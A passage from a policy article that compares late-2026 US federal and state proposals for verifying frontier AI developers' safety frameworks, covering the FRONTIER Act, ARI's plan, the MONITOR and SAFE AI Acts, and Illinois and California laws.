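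King points out other gaps. Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier if it sold nothing. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even though training is becoming more efficient.

It is also unclear what would happen after a bad assessment. Bullock noted that under the June draft, a company that hired its verifier and opened its records might not have to act on the findings. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only once danger is imminent. Fathom, which promotes verification organizations and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early.

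### Who would do the verifying, and for whom

The first practical problem is that hardly anybody does this work yet. In August 2026 ARI wrote that "no healthy IVO market exists today", using the common abbreviation for these organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology also says, in its notes on OpenAI's blueprint, that the private assessors would have to start from scratch. It adds that the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading developers to assess.

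King expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and experts from national AI safety institutes. That may eventually prove true, but it takes years to build an organization that can test whether a skilled attacker can get past a biological filter, and the best testers can earn more working for the developers.

The second problem is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Bullock expects this to lower standards in Illinois, as auditors compete to give their clients the least trouble. King thinks competition will improve quality, because no developer would want a verifier known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive, and a company with a weak framework has reason to avoid one.

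The FRONTIER Act guards against biased or shoddy assessments by letting the Commerce Department revoke an assessor's licence. This would work only if officials could recognise a bad assessment, which takes much the same expertise as doing a good one.

Suppose four of five licensed verifiers would reject the second company's biological threshold. The company could still get it approved by choosing the fifth. This could happen even if every verifier is honest, because "acceptable" risk has no agreed meaning and reasonable experts would differ.

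Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, thinks the FRONTIER Act is a real step forward. But he draws on financial auditing to argue that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent. A verifier who arrives every six months can examine a decision to release a model only if somebody recorded the test results and objections at the time. California's attorney general ran into this difficulty with OpenAI.

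### Standards written by the government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would instead let the government decide what makes a safety framework adequate, by requiring frameworks to meet federal minimum standards. The plan would cover developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, whatever their revenue, so it would include King's research company with no customers.

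A developer would first write a framework covering five dangers: biological, chemical and similar weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. For each, it would have to explain how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient, and define its thresholds in terms of test results or model behaviour. It would also have to state when it would stop development or release. A promise like xAI's to review unspecified tiers would fail at this stage.

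The developer would file the framework with a federal regulator, which would publish it in a public catalogue. The regulator would then set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, using companies' published commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and examiners' findings. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle, so the standards would not simply average current practice. No cycle's standards could give the public a lower margin of safety than the previous cycle's.

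Government examiners would check both whether companies follow their frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate. One team would test the models, and another would examine how the company works, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

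Private verifiers could join in stages. At first the government would do everything. Once the regulator was satisfied that there were enough competent verifiers for a given danger, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the last stage, two private verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations, and it would always judge adequacy itself.

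In the example with five verifiers, the company could still choose the lenient one to check its adherence, but the government would assign a second from the other four. ARI proposes that any marked difference between their findings trigger a review. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That cap would be awkward in such a small industry, because with only five developers as clients, a 20% cap would require every verifier to earn the same amount from each.

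### Whether government standards would keep up

The usual objection to this approach is that standards go out of date. King calls it a mistake to write today's technical criteria into a statute, because the numbers will soon be wrong and the criteria may not apply at all. Regulators may need to look beyond the model to how customers adapt and use it. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argued in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Fathom has an interest in this argument because it promotes the private verifiers that would replace such rules.

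ARI's plan partly avoids the problem, because it would put the list of dangers and the procedure in the statute and leave the standards to the regulator. But OSHA also had the power to revise its limits, and the courts threw out its attempt to revise hundreds of them at once. A developer facing an expensive new standard could also sue, which might keep the old standard in force for years.

The rule against lowering safety margins would also be hard to apply when tests change. Suppose the first standard requires a company's biological filters to stop 95 of 100 attacks in a test. Two years later attackers have better methods, and the best available filter stops 80 of 100 on a harder test. Requiring 80 on the harder test could be stricter in practice than the old standard, but a critic could call it a reduction. The regulator would need a way to compare the tests, and ARI doesn't give one.

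ARI proposes letting senior officials immediately halt development or release when a sudden danger arises. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. These limits would give the company more protection than it has now. ARI reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

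Capacity is the more serious objection. Trahan's office put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, and the June draft would have raised it to $100 million. ARI wants special pay and hiring powers, perhaps those of a national laboratory, but a hostile administration could leave the posts empty. Bullock noted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Under ARI's plan, an unwilling regulator could not lower the standards but could leave them unchanged for as long as it held office.

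Private verifiers do not remove this dependence. The same Commerce Department would license them, read their reports and decide whether to act.

### The bills in December 2026

The newest federal bills differ mainly in who does the checking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Verification organizations would do the assessment. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before any internal or external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and describe the third, the revised FRONTIER Act, as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal standards.

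| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer chooses | Adherence |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due in May 2027 | A state-approved verifier, if the developer wants one | Safety and risk, under the state's criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a registry from 2029 | Nobody has to audit developers | The auditors' own standards |
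| California's November recommendations | Four draft bills | Independent bodies | Adequacy, against state standards |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Pending in the House; Trahan revised it in November | Verifiers and auditors the developer chooses | Adequacy for the largest developers, adherence for the next tier |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Verifiers, with government approval of releases | Whether a model may be released |
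| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Adequacy, against government standards |
| ARI's plan | Proposal from an advocacy group | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Both |

None of the measures in the table that are already law requires a review of adequacy; only bills, drafts and proposals do. The state laws have therefore not crowded out stronger ideas, but Illinois's audits are the only evidence so far that they lead to stronger laws.

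The federal bills will be hard to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when any unpassed bills lapse. In September, LegiScan listed the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in a House committee. Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Bullock described him as a longtime supporter of overriding state AI laws, so regaining his support might require restoring some of the override. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and even if it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

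The quickest change may come from the White House. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audits begin.
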